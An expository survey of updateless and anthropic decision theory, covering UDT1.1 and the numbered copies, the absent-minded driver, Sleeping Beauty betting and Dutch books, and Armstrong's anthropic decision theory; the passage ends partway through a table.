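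An agent could judge her choices by their logical consequences and still condition on her observations. In Newcomb's problem she would take one box, because a predictor who runs her algorithm gets the same answer she does. In the counterfactual mugging she would keep her $100, because she has seen how the coin landed and no longer gives weight to the other outcome. Participants in the LessWrong discussions attributed this combination to timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky was developing when Dai wrote his post.

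An agent could also act on her prior without using logical consequences. A causal decision theorist does this if she binds herself to taking only one box before the predictor studies her, but she must have the chance to do it by then.

An agent who follows UDT can do the whole calculation after the predictor has left. The policy she arrives at is the one her algorithm implements everywhere, including in the predictor's model of her, so she doesn't need to have committed to it beforehand.

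One early reader of Dai's work objected that the appeal to logical consequences may be circular. In Newcomb's problem, UDT1's choice depends on how someone writes the world program. If the program calls S for both the agent and the predictor's model, UDT1 takes one box. If the writer gives the model a separate subroutine, S₁, and holds S₁'s output fixed while varying S's, UDT1 takes both boxes, as a causal decision theorist would recommend. The description of the problem may not show which version is right, because two computations can have different code and still agree on the inputs that matter.

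Dai's formula leaves this to M, which is supposed to infer that S and S₁ must agree even if the program names them separately. The objection therefore applies most strongly to M, which nobody knows how to build.

It is also unclear how much the prior should leave out. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) presents UDT as a way for an agent to make commitments retroactively, since she could not think through every possible commitment when she came into existence. On that reading, Dai asked her to use her earlier beliefs about logic as well as her earlier beliefs about the world.

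### The numbered copies

An agent could evaluate one output at a time or a whole policy, and neither logical consequences nor the prior determines which it should do. Dai's 2009 formula evaluates the possible outputs for the input the agent has received. In February 2010, he published a case in which this approach can fail.

Omega tells an agent that it has just copied her and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns her own number and chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one. Both want to maximize the total the copies receive.

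| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A | A | $0 |
| f₂ | B | B | $0 |
| f₃ | A | B | $20 |
| f₄ | B | A | $20 |

The best policies are easy to see, but UDT1 does not compare policies. Copy 1 runs S on the input "1" and evaluates the consequences of returning A, which depend on what S would return on the input "2".

Suppose M predicts that if copy 1 returns A, copy 2 would too. By symmetry, M predicts the same for B, so both outputs appear to be worth nothing. If M instead predicts that copy 2 would make the opposite choice, both outputs appear to be worth $20, so copy 1 is indifferent and might as well return A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also returns A, so they get nothing.

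Dai wrote that he had been assuming the best overall policy would emerge once each output took account of the others. He had often described UDT1 as if it searched for a policy. In the urn example, he suggested approximating the right predictions by generating random functions from histories to predictions and keeping the best. A comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* came even closer to the eventual correction, proposing that the algorithm work out the lookup table its creator would have written with unlimited time and return its entry for X.

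### UDT1.1

Dai's correction, UDT1.1, first considers every mapping from inputs to outputs that it might implement, works out the logical consequences of each, and picks the best. It then looks up the output that this mapping gives for the input it has received.

In McAllister's formal version, f is one of these mappings, and M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would have the histories in E if the algorithm implemented f. The value of a mapping is

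EU(f) = Σₑ M(f, E) · U(E)

The algorithm finds the mapping f* with the highest value and returns f*(X). Since the choice of f* doesn't depend on X, the algorithm could calculate f* once and then look up its answers. Each input includes the agent's entire memory, so a single mapping can describe a plan with many steps.

For the numbered copies, f₁ and f₂ each have an expected utility of 0, and f₃ and f₄ each have an expected utility of 20. Dai had UDT1.1 pick f₃, which has copy 1 return A and copy 2 return B.

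The copies still have to break the tie between f₃ and f₄ in the same way. Because they run the same code, any fixed rule works, such as taking the first mapping in alphabetical order. If each copy tossed her own coin, they would pick different mappings half the time. If copy 1 followed f₃ and copy 2 followed f₄, for example, both would choose A and get nothing.

Some readers thought UDT1.1 was little more than a rule for breaking ties. In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant answered with a game that has a single best policy. An experimenter puts Alice and Bob in separate rooms and tells each of them which of two buttons to press. Their instructions may differ. They win $500 each if both obey, $100 each if only one does, and nothing if neither does.

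The participant had in mind a proof-based version of UDT1, which searches for a theorem of the form "if everyone who receives my instruction does this, the payoff will be that". It can't readily find one because Alice's payoff also depends on what Bob does, and his instruction may be different. UDT1.1 can prove what follows if everyone obeys, because "obey" is a mapping that gives an action for each instruction.

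Another participant replied that obeying is better whatever the other player does, so UDT1 should be able to solve the game unless it treats Alice's obedience as making Bob's less likely. The two participants were assuming different kinds of M. An M that gives sensible probabilities might solve this game one output at a time, while one that accepts only proofs might not.

Dai offered UDT1.1 as a solution only for agents with the same source code and preferences. He warned that if logical links between choices can fail to coordinate the two numbered copies, who want the same thing, they may also fail to produce fair outcomes in the harder case of agents who want different things.

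### Whether UDT1 needed correcting

McAllister argued in an exchange with Nesov and Dai that some UDT1 agents already win the numbered-copies game. Dai's theory does not specify M, so a designer could choose one with the following predictions:

| | If she returns A | If she returns B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 expects | copy 2 returns B, total $20 | copy 2 returns B, total $0 |
| Copy 2 expects | copy 1 returns A, total $0 | copy 1 returns A, total $20 |

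Copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and both predictions about the other turn out to be correct.

Nesov called this cheating. McAllister had chosen M to produce an answer he already knew, and the same trick could produce an agent that makes the worst possible choice in any game. Nesov thought M should be a general procedure for estimating how programs behave, which the designer should not adjust for each problem.

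McAllister then looked for conditions on M that do not mention the right answer. He required M to predict with certainty what would follow from each output, and to predict correctly the utility of the output that the agent actually returns. M also had to predict correctly what would have happened if someone had intervened to change only the output for one input.

Under these conditions, each copy treats the other's choice as fixed. If both were going to return A, copy 1 would know that returning B would earn $20, so she would not return A. The same argument rules out both returning B. This leaves only two functions, one that leads to f₃ and one that leads to f₄.

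Nesov asked which one M would actually give. Nothing in the problem favours either, so he saw no reason for M to be certain. McAllister agreed that the designer would need a further rule, such as alphabetical order. The tie therefore remains, but the designer now breaks it when choosing M. Dai had a similar doubt, since he saw nothing in UDT1 that would treat the two possibilities differently.

McAllister did not expect his conditions to work in every game. They can fail in a slightly changed version of this one, where the numbered copies win a total of $100 if both choose A, $200 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If each copy is certain that the other will choose A, each does best by choosing A, and McAllister's conditions allow this. UDT1.1 has both choose B because $200 is more than $100.

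*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* shows that, for an agent without memory, the best policy always passes when she checks her acts one at a time using CDT and SIA, though some worse policies pass too. SIA is a rule for assigning probabilities to one's location.

### When one act at a time is enough

UDT1.1 solves the coordination problem but requires a great deal of computation. Suppose an agent chooses between two acts before each of five observations, and each observation is a 0 or a 1. She might have to choose at any of 31 histories, so there are 2³¹ policies, or about 2.1 billion. With ten observations, the number of policies has 308 digits. Diffractor noted that there is no general shortcut, because for any policy someone can construct an environment that rewards that policy and punishes every other.

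Choosing one act at a time takes much less computation than choosing a whole policy, and Diffractor asked when the two give the same result. They do if a policy's expected utility is a sum in which each term depends on only one choice, because the agent can then maximize each term separately, as she does in the urn example. More exactly, raising the probability of an act in one situation must change expected utility by the same amount whatever she does in other situations.

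The numbered copies fail this condition. If copy 1 chooses A with probability p₁ and copy 2 independently does so with probability p₂, their expected total is

20 · (p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂)

Raising p₁ changes this at a rate of 20(1 − 2p₂), so it helps if copy 2 will probably choose B and hurts if she will probably choose A. Copy 1 therefore can't evaluate her own choice without estimating copy 2's.

Diffractor first looked at environments in which changing one act has the same effect on the probability of each next observation, whatever the rest of the policy is. One can then measure how strongly a choice in one situation influences what happens in another. An influence of 0.03, for example, means that switching from one act to the other changes the probability of the next observation by three percentage points. Roughly, when the prior probability of the agent's situation is much larger than her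 influence on earlier events, she should concentrate on making that situation go well.

Even in these environments, choosing one act at a time may not produce the best policy. In the example that Diffractor called the Surprise Game, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. She gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The probability that it is prepared equals p, the probability that she fights, so her expected utility is

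0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

Always taking the safe reward gives 0.5, and always fighting gives 0. The best policy is to fight a quarter of the time, which gives 0.5625. Whether she should fight slightly more often depends on how often she already expects to fight.

UDT1.01 is an attempt to work with such estimates. The agent starts with beliefs about her own policy, works out which act it would be better to perform slightly more often, and performs it. In the Surprise Game, she fights if her estimate of the probability that she will fight is below 1/4, and takes the safe reward if it is above 1/4. If her beliefs track her behaviour, the estimate should settle near 1/4, and she will end up fighting about a quarter of the time without any random device.

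The same rule would coordinate the numbered copies if they both believed that copy 1 was more likely to choose A than B, and copy 2 more likely to choose B than A. If they instead believed that each copy had a 30% chance of choosing A, both would choose A and get nothing.

In general, the rule searches for policies that small changes can't improve, and these may be worse than the best policy. Diffractor hoped this would matter less in realistic problems, where there are many directions in which to improve a policy.

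Planning everything in advance is also difficult because an agent has to carry out long calculations to compare policies, and the results are themselves information that she had no plan for. Planning how to respond to those results too would take a larger plan and still more calculation. UDT1.01 therefore lets her respond to such results as they arrive, but requires that she do no worse than if she had committed in advance and ignored them.

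Diffractor reported a proof that, under strong assumptions, mixing a little UDT1.01 into an agent's existing way of responding helps at least as much as mixing in a little of any alternative. But the method did not work when the agent's beliefs came directly from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Diffractor planned ten posts and promised the full algorithm in the eighth, but the series stopped after five.

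## The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) described a driver who sits in a bar, planning his trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he ends up at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

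The driver's preferences stay the same, and he knew at the bar that he would reach an intersection. Yet when he gets there, he seems to have a reason to change his plan.

### Planning at the bar

If the driver can't randomize, always exiting gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1, so he should plan to continue. If he can randomize, let p be the probability that he continues at each intersection. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

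V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

V is highest at p = 2/3, where its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero and its value is 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection would give him an expected 1.25. *The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) calls the choice with the highest value at this stage planning-optimal.

Randomizing helps him only because he may face the same situation twice on one trip. If he could face it only once, his expected payoff would be linear in p, so either p = 0 or p = 1, which involve no randomizing, would do at least as well as any value in between.

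### Reconsidering on the road

Suppose the driver has planned always to continue and now sees an intersection. He passes both intersections on every trip, so he gives each a probability of 1/2. Exiting seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice as much as his plan. But if this reasoning is sound, he would have exited at the first intersection, so he must be at the first one now, where he should continue. If he always continues, however, each intersection again has a probability of 1/2, and exiting again seems better.

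Randomizing does not remove the conflict. The driver always reaches the first intersection, and he reaches the second with probability p. Over many trips, a fraction 1/(1 + p) of the intersections he sees are first ones. With p = 2/3, he should be 60% confident that he is at the first. If he keeps that belief and considers continuing with a new probability r for the rest of the trip, his expected payoff is

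0.6 · (4r − 3r²) + 0.4 · (4 − 3r)

This is largest at r = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to r = 2/3. He would therefore like to exit more often than he planned. Piccione and Rubinstein found only one plan that he would never want to revise in this way, which is to continue with probability 4/9. Evaluated at the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19.

This calculation holds his belief at 60% while his choice varies. But if he would have made the same choice at an earlier intersection, his choice should also affect how likely he is to have passed one. Putting 1/(1 + p) in place of the fixed belief gives

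[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)] / (1 + p) = (8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

This peaks at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, where its value is about 1.67. Continuing with that probability is worth only about 1.28 by the measure he used at the bar.

### Counting the same trip twice

The numerator of the last formula is twice V(p). A trip that ends at home or at the motel passes two intersections, so the sum counts it twice, although the driver receives its payoff once.

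Imagine 900 trips with p = 2/3. On average, 300 end in the disastrous area, 200 at home and 400 at the motel, for a total payoff of 1,200, or 4/3 per trip. The driver sees 1,500 intersections on these trips. If he writes down the trip's final payoff at every intersection, the entries add up to 2,400, or 1.6 per intersection. Lowering p to 0.53 raises the average entry because he sees fewer intersections, but it lowers the average payoff per trip.

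A participant in a LessWrong discussion of the problem derived the 0.53 answer and wrote that the formula correctly predicts the average payoff across intersections but is not what the driver should maximize. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) identifies the same error in a bet on a coin, where the agent's belief introduces a factor of two and EDT introduces it again.

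The belief itself can still be useful. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) replaces the driver with a passenger who has no control over the car, which continues with probability 1/2 at each intersection. At the start and at every intersection, someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, the probability of that is 1/4, so a ticket loses $5 on average. At an intersection, he gives it a probability of 1/3, so a ticket seems to gain $3.33 on average.

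He should refuse at the start and buy at the intersections. With probability 1/2 he buys one losing ticket, with probability 1/4 he buys two losing tickets, and with probability 1/4 he buys two winning ones. The policy is worth

0.5 × (−30) + 0.25 × (−60) + 0.25 × (200 − 60) = $5

The ticket pays out separately for each intersection where the driver buys it, so he can decide correctly whether to buy it by averaging over intersections. But he gets home only once per trip, however many intersections he has seen.

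### Action-optimality

Aumann and colleagues accepted the 60% belief but disputed how much the driver can decide. They argued that at an intersection he can determine only what he does there, though he knows that the same reasoning applies at the other one. A probability is action-optimal if, when he expects to use it at the other intersection, he can do no better than to use it at this one.

Let q be the probability with which he continues at the other intersection, and p the probability he is considering here. At the first intersection, p is worth p(4 − 3q), and at the second it is worth 4 − 3p. Weighting these by 1/(1 + q) and q/(1 + q) gives

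[p(4 − 6q) + 4q] / (1 + q)

If q is below 2/3, he should continue for certain, and if q is above 2/3, he should exit for certain. At q = 2/3 the coefficient of p is zero, so he is indifferent. Exiting has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, since someone who continues at the first intersection can expect a payoff of 2. He therefore has no reason to change the plan he made at the bar.

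Continuing instead of exiting gains 4 − 3q at the first intersection and loses 3 at the second, which the driver reaches with probability q. The combined effect is 4 − 3q − 3q = 4 − 6q, which equals the slope of V at q and so explains the agreement. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) proved a general version in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. A policy is stable under CDT with beliefs of this kind exactly when expected utility has no upward slope in any direction the policy can change. The best policy always meets this condition.

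Three ways of deciding at an intersection therefore use the same rule for belief but give different advice.

| What the driver assumes at an intersection | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| His choice governs the rest of the trip, and his belief about where he is stays fixed | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| His choice governs both intersections, and his belief varies with it | 0.53 | 1.28 |
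| His choice governs this intersection only | 2/3 | 1.33 |

An agent who follows EDT can also arrive at 2/3 by changing his belief about which intersection he is at. He gives the three kinds of trip the same probabilities as he did at the bar, then divides each trip's probability equally among the intersections on it. His expected payoff is again V(p), because each trip keeps its original probability. Tewolde and colleagues therefore pair EDT with these beliefs and CDT with the 60% kind. Piccione and Rubinstein warned that someone with equal-division beliefs may accept repeated bets that lose money on average if he values each offer separately.

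In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied that Aumann and colleagues had presented one possible assumption about control as the only correct one. They asked why a driver who changes his mind should treat the change as a one-time event that is no evidence of what he will do when he next faces identical circumstances.

They also proposed a test in which a program computes the driver's probability of continuing at each intersection, then offers to replace itself with a program that uses some other fixed probability. If the first program gives 2/3, and the driver believes he refused any earlier offer, switching to 1/3 seems to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. The only probability that never gives him a reason to switch is 4/9. But a driver who accepts 1/3 whenever it is offered will accept at the first intersection, and V(1/3) is only 1. The test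 favours 4/9 because it assumes that he can accept now without having accepted before, although he would have had the same reasons to accept then. Piccione and Rubinstein conceded that it would be easy to find a test that 4/9 fails.

### Dai's comparison

Dai discussed the problem on LessWrong soon after proposing UDT. He considered UDT essentially equivalent to planning-optimality in cases like this. In his UDT1 version, the algorithm receives a random string at each intersection and returns "exit" for one third of the possible strings. It never computes the probability of being at the first intersection.

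He asked why Aumann and colleagues had defined a second standard, action-optimality, when the driver could remember the best plan or work it out again at each intersection. Action-optimality is more complicated, and a choice that meets it may not be the best one. Suppose the payoffs were 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the end of the highway. A driver who always exits knows that he is at the first intersection. He expects that if he continued he would exit at the second and get nothing, so exiting is action-optimal, even though always continuing would give him 2.

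The driver may also have no action-optimal choice. With the original payoffs and no way to randomize, his best plan at the bar is to continue. But if he expects to continue at the other intersection, he should exit here, since exiting is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he expects to exit at the other intersection, he must be at the first one, and continuing would get him home for a payoff of 4. Neither choice is stable, but under UDT he still continues.

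Aumann and colleagues reportedly thought the case without randomization was not particularly interesting, but Piccione and Rubinstein thought it showed the paradox in its strongest form. In their view, rationality concerns choice from whatever options an agent has, and these may not include a random device.

Dai's criticism is weaker if action-optimality only has to confirm an existing plan. Aumann and colleagues assumed a planning stage, held that the driver could coordinate his choices only then, and concluded that he should follow his plan. Under UDT, he can select the plan at an intersection, even if he never stopped at the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein called commitment to the best initial plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but were unsure how to explain its conflict with the driver's reasoning on the road.

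Board showed in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* that the two standards can differ further when an agent's situations don't divide into separate groups of indistinguishable ones. For example, a driver could recognize the first intersection when he is there, but be unable to rule out that he is at the first when he is at the second. In such cases, a planning-optimal choice may not be action-optimal.

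The practical argument for the weaker standard is that it takes less computation. Tewolde and colleagues showed that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the agent faces only one kind of situation, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that one can find approximate CDT-stable policies efficiently if moderate precision is enough. Such work applies to AI systems that discard private data or run as several copies that can't share what they know. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) nevertheless takes the value of the whole policy, judged beforehand, as the quantity to maximize.

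### The case for 0.53

Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, defend the answer that the driver should continue with a probability p of about 0.53. They argue that he learns something when he sees an exit. They divide the trip into two periods and distinguish six positions, one for each combination of period and final destination. In one of them, the driver took the first exit in the first period and is now on the road to the disastrous area. Seeing an exit rules this position out. If the two periods of each trip are equally likely, conditioning gives a probability of 1/(1 + p) of being at the first exit, and maximizing expected payoff then gives 0.53.

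In their view, the driver at the bar and the driver on the road have different evidence, so they may rationally prefer different policies. If he must choose at the bar and can't change his mind, he should choose 2/3. If he can decide on the road, he should choose 0.53, and he would regret having committed to anything else.

Milano and Perea also question action-optimality's assumption that the driver's choice at one exit can change while his choice at the other stays fixed. The driver is the same person at both exits and reasons the same way, so if he changed his mind at one, he probably would at the other too. A defender of UDT can agree, but would add that each trip should still count once.

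Their further argument concerns bets on whether the driver will reach home or the motel, either of which they call a safe harbour. Someone offers one bet at the bar and another at every exit he sees. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3, so that his chance of a safe harbour is also 2/3, and that he doesn't raise this estimate when he sees an exit. The construction in their proof then gives these bets, in dollars:

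| Where the trip ends | Bet at the bar | Bets at the exits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home or motel | +2.00 | −1.25 twice | −0.50 |
| Disastrous area | −3.50 | +3.00 once | −0.50 |

If his probability of a safe harbour is 2/3, each single bet seems to him to be worth about 17 cents. But if he accepts every offer, he loses 50 cents wherever he ends up. Milano and Perea prove that he avoids a sure loss from all such pairs of bets only if his odds of a safe harbour double when he sees an exit. In this example, they should rise from 2:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8.

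They conclude that only their solution protects him from a sure loss. But the theorem constrains his beliefs, not how often he should continue. A driver can satisfy it with any probability of continuing by doubling the odds. For example, one who continues with probability 2/3 raises his estimate to 0.8. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.53 to 2/3.

The argument also requires him to value the exit bet one offer at a time. Milano and Perea justify this by noting that he has no immediate control over his bet at the other exit. But in arguing for 0.53, they assume that the probability he chooses will apply at both exits.

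If he treated bets in the same way, their solution would expose him to a sure loss. Suppose he continues with probability 0.53, so that when he sees an exit, his probability of a safe harbour is about 0.69. The bar bet costs him $2.20 in a safe harbour and pays $3 otherwise. Each exit bet pays $1 in a safe harbour and costs $4 otherwise. At the bar, the first bet seems worth about 26 cents. At an exit, if he assumes that he will accept at both, betting seems worth 0.69 × $2 − 0.31 × $4, or about 14 cents. But if he accepts every bet, he loses 20 cents in a safe harbour and $1 otherwise.

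An updateless driver would not accept either losing combination. He compares complete betting policies, and one that loses money on every trip is worse than refusing every bet. In the first example, accepting at every exit is worth (2/3) × (−2.50) + (1/3) × 3, or about −67 cents, so he would take the bar bet and decline the others. He can work this out without deciding how likely he is to be at the first exit.

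### Whether the driver's location is an event

In a reply on LessWrong, one user denies that the driver has a probability of being at the first intersection. On this view, an event must be definitely true or false on each run of an experiment. On a trip that passes both intersections, "I am at the first intersection" is true at one time and false at another, so it isn't an event and the driver can't condition on it. "I reach an intersection" is an event, but it is true on every trip, so learning it changes nothing and the driver continues to maximize V(p).

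As a related solution, Piccione and Rubinstein suggested that one might give up maximizing expected utility with beliefs about states that depend on what the agent does. In the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, the state of the world does not depend on the agent's actions, but the driver reaches the second intersection only by continuing at the first.

A defender of centred worlds would say that "I am at the first intersection" is definite at any given moment. Milano and Perea's six positions exclude one another, so conditioning on them is mathematically well defined. The objection then becomes a restriction on which possibilities count as events, and that restriction needs a separate defence.

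The passenger's tickets show that this may make little difference. If he gives a probability of 1/3 to passing both exits, he will pay up to $33.33 for a ticket at an intersection. If he instead compares policies without assigning any probability to his location, he expects to buy 1.5 tickets per trip and collect $50 in prizes, so his limit is again $33.33 per ticket.

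## Sleeping Beauty, copies and the meaning of probability

Tickets like the passenger's also work in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and doesn't remember the first waking during the second. Suppose that each time she wakes, someone offers her a ticket that costs x dollars and pays $1 if the coin landed tails.

On Sunday she can treat this as a choice between policies. If she always buys, she loses x once on heads and gains 1 − x twice on tails, so the policy is worth

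½ · (−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

If every purchase counts, buying has positive expected value when the price x is below 2/3 of a dollar. If the seller counts only one purchase per experiment, buying is worth ½ · (−x) + ½ · (1 − x) = ½ − x, so Beauty should pay at most 50 cents. She uses a probability of 1/2 for heads in both calculations and never needs the probability that today is Monday.

People often conclude that Beauty should act as if heads had a probability of 1/3 when bets pay at each waking, and 1/2 when they pay once per experiment. *Beauty and the Bets*, a LessWrong post that defends the answer 1/2, calls this a misconception and argues that both camps can work out the same odds. Suppose Beauty can buy a ticket at each waking for x dollars that pays $1 on tails, but only Monday's purchase counts. If she answers 1/3, she considers the three possible wakings equally likely. A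 Tuesday ticket costs and pays nothing, so she values buying at (1/3)(−x) + (1/3)(1 − x), which is positive when x is below 50 cents. This is the right limit, and she reaches it while still believing that heads has a probability of 1/3.

### Four kinds of Beauty

Those who answer 1/2 are called halfers, and those who answer 1/3 are called thirders. How much Beauty will pay for a ticket when she wakes depends on which answer she accepts and on her decision theory. Under CDT, she considers only the ticket in front of her. Under EDT, she takes her purchase as evidence that, if the coin landed tails, she also buys a ticket at her other waking, so she counts the gain or loss in that case twice.

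| Probability of heads | Decision theory | Value she puts on buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | CDT | (2/3)(1 − x) − (1/3)x | $0.67 |
| 1/2 | EDT | (1/2) · 2(1 − x) − (1/2)x | $0.67 |
| 1/2 | CDT | (1/2)(1 − x) − (1/2)x | $0.50 |
| 1/3 | EDT | (2/3) · 2(1 − x) − (1/3)x | $0.80 |

A halfer who follows CDT turns down a ticket at 60 cents, although buying at that price earns an average of 10 cents per experiment. A thirder who follows EDT makes the opposite mistake. At 75 cents she thinks buying is worth about 8 cents, but a policy of buying loses an average of 12.5 cents per experiment, and at 80 cents it loses 20. She counts the second waking twice, once in her belief and again in the payoff, as the absent-minded driver did when he arrived at 0.53.

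The limit of 2/3 does not depend on the assumption that Beauty wants the highest average winnings. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) objects to that assumption and considers a bettor who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run. Her best strategy is then the same whether she works it out beforehand or on waking. Suppose she stakes a fraction f of her wealth on tails at even odds each time she wakes. Her expected growth is ½ log(1 − f) + ½ · 2 log(1 + f), which is largest at f = 1/3. An ordinary gambler who gave tails a probability of 2/3 would stake the same fraction.

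### Who can be made to lose for certain

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes one that Christopher Hitchcock published in 2004 against halfers. Rachael Briggs constructed another in 2010 against thirders who follow evidential decision theory (EDT).

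| | Sunday's bet | Bet at each waking | Total on heads | Total on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's book | −15 on heads, +15 on tails | +10 on heads, −10 on tails | −5 | 15 − 20 = −5 |
| Briggs's book | +15 on heads, −15 on tails | −20 on heads, +5 on tails | −5 | −15 + 10 = −5 |

The halfer considers each bet exactly fair, so a tiny bonus is enough to make her accept. But Hitchcock's Dutch book works only against a halfer who follows CDT. A halfer who follows EDT would value the bet at ½ · 10 − ½ · 20 = −5 each time she wakes, and would refuse it.

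The bookmaker must not use information that Beauty lacks. Suppose that on Sunday he sells a thirder a bet that gains 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, and on Monday a bet that gains 10 on tails and loses 20 on heads. She would lose 5 either way, but only if he never repeats the second offer on Tuesday. If she knows he won't, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, so she lowers her probability of tails to 1/2 and refuses. If he does repeat it, she gains 5 on tails. Hitchcock's test for a fair book is that the bookmaker could go to sleep and lose his memory along with Beauty.

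Briggs proved that thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are both immune to Dutch books in problems of this kind. Let P(W) be the ordinary probability of world W, N(W) the number of times Beauty wakes in it, and X(W) what one bet pays there. Both of these agents accept a bet when

Σ P(W) · N(W) · X(W) > 0

The thirder gets the factor N(W) from her belief, since she gives more probability to worlds where she wakes more often, while the halfer gets it from the payoff, since she expects to accept the bet at every waking. The sum is also the value of the policy of accepting, so an updateless agent would follow the same rule. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* adds that when the payoffs from different wakings add up, a thirder who follows CDT always maximizes her overall expected payout, but a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not.

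Halfers have questioned what such results prove about belief. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a post on a philosophy blog, argues that being vulnerable to a Dutch book does not make a halfer irrational. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) rejects CDT as unsuitable for the problem. The halfer would then be left with EDT, which would keep her safe from Hitchcock's book.

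Conitzer found that EDT does not always protect her. Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. In his variant, she wakes on both days, and the rooms have colours. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. The bookmaker offers two bets:

- Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands on "grey".
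- Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the second coin landed on "opposite".

If she accepts everything, she always loses 2 overall. On "grey" she gains 22 and loses 24, and on "opposite" she loses 20 and gains 9 twice.

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three equally likely possibilities remain, and in two of them the second coin landed on "opposite". Under CDT, the bet has an expected return of (2/3) × 33 = 22, so she won't pay 24 for it. Under EDT, she reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she would also accept in a black one, since nothing favours either colour. Accepting then seems to be worth (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4. She reasons the same way in a black room. Halfers and thirders both assign these probabilities, so the result is the same for either.

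The evidential Beauty wrongly ignores the case where she wakes in a black room and then a grey one. The white walls rule that case out, but it is one of the cases in which her policy loses 24. Evaluated beforehand, accepting the second bet in both colours is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3, so an updateless agent would take only the first bet. Like the decider who says yea, she treats her choice as linked to choices in other situations but gives no weight to a situation that her observation excludes.

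Beauty could avoid this result by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one, but Conitzer finds this implausible. If Kim is kind to the person on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. The example also works without amnesia, since two people with a shared account and the same way of reasoning could replace Beauty's two wakings. Conitzer considers the result a serious objection to EDT, though he leaves open whether a restricted version could survive.

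CDT with thirding does better here, and it can sometimes replace policy selection even when there is a predictor. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor with 75% accuracy who tosses a coin, fills the opaque box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. The agent then chooses once on heads and twice on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty, so a thirder gives a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation, which is enough for CDT to favour one-boxing. But if the predictor's behaviour can jump as the agent's probabilities of acting change, no reasonable way of assigning beliefs about location always makes the best policy acceptable under CDT.

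### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

The two answers correspond to two assumptions about anthropic probability. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Beauty keeps the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds and treats herself as a random observer within the actual one, which gives heads a probability of 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she treats herself as a random member of all possible observers, which gives heads a probability of 1/3.

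In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) does not choose between them. He argues that Dutch books cannot settle the question because they depend on an assumption about how much Beauty's later selves care about one another. His anthropic decision theory (ADT), which he calls the anthropic version of UDT, uses only the ordinary probabilities, the agent's utility function and the links between agents' choices.

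An agent who follows ADT looks for a self-confirming link, a restriction on the agents' joint choices that comes true if they all believe it. For identical copies, "We will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "We will choose differently" is not, because copies who believed it would still act alike. If the other agents would adopt the link too, the agent adopts it and then maximizes expected utility.

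Agents who differ can also have linked decisions. Suppose each agent has a 50% chance of liking how the tickets look and so valuing them at 5 cents more. The agents can still assume that they will choose alike when the price is below $0.67 or above $0.72, but not in between. Agents who want different things also need to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, which Armstrong does not cover.

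In his main example, each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a ticket that pays out on tails. He also considers a version without a Sunday, in which a machine creates one person on heads and two on tails. The possible people are Beauty and Snow White, and on heads each is equally likely to be the one who exists. The highest price an agent should pay for a ticket depends on what she cares about.

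| What she cares about | Value of the policy of buying | Highest price | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cause, or everyone's total welfare | 1 − 3x/2 | $0.67 | SIA |
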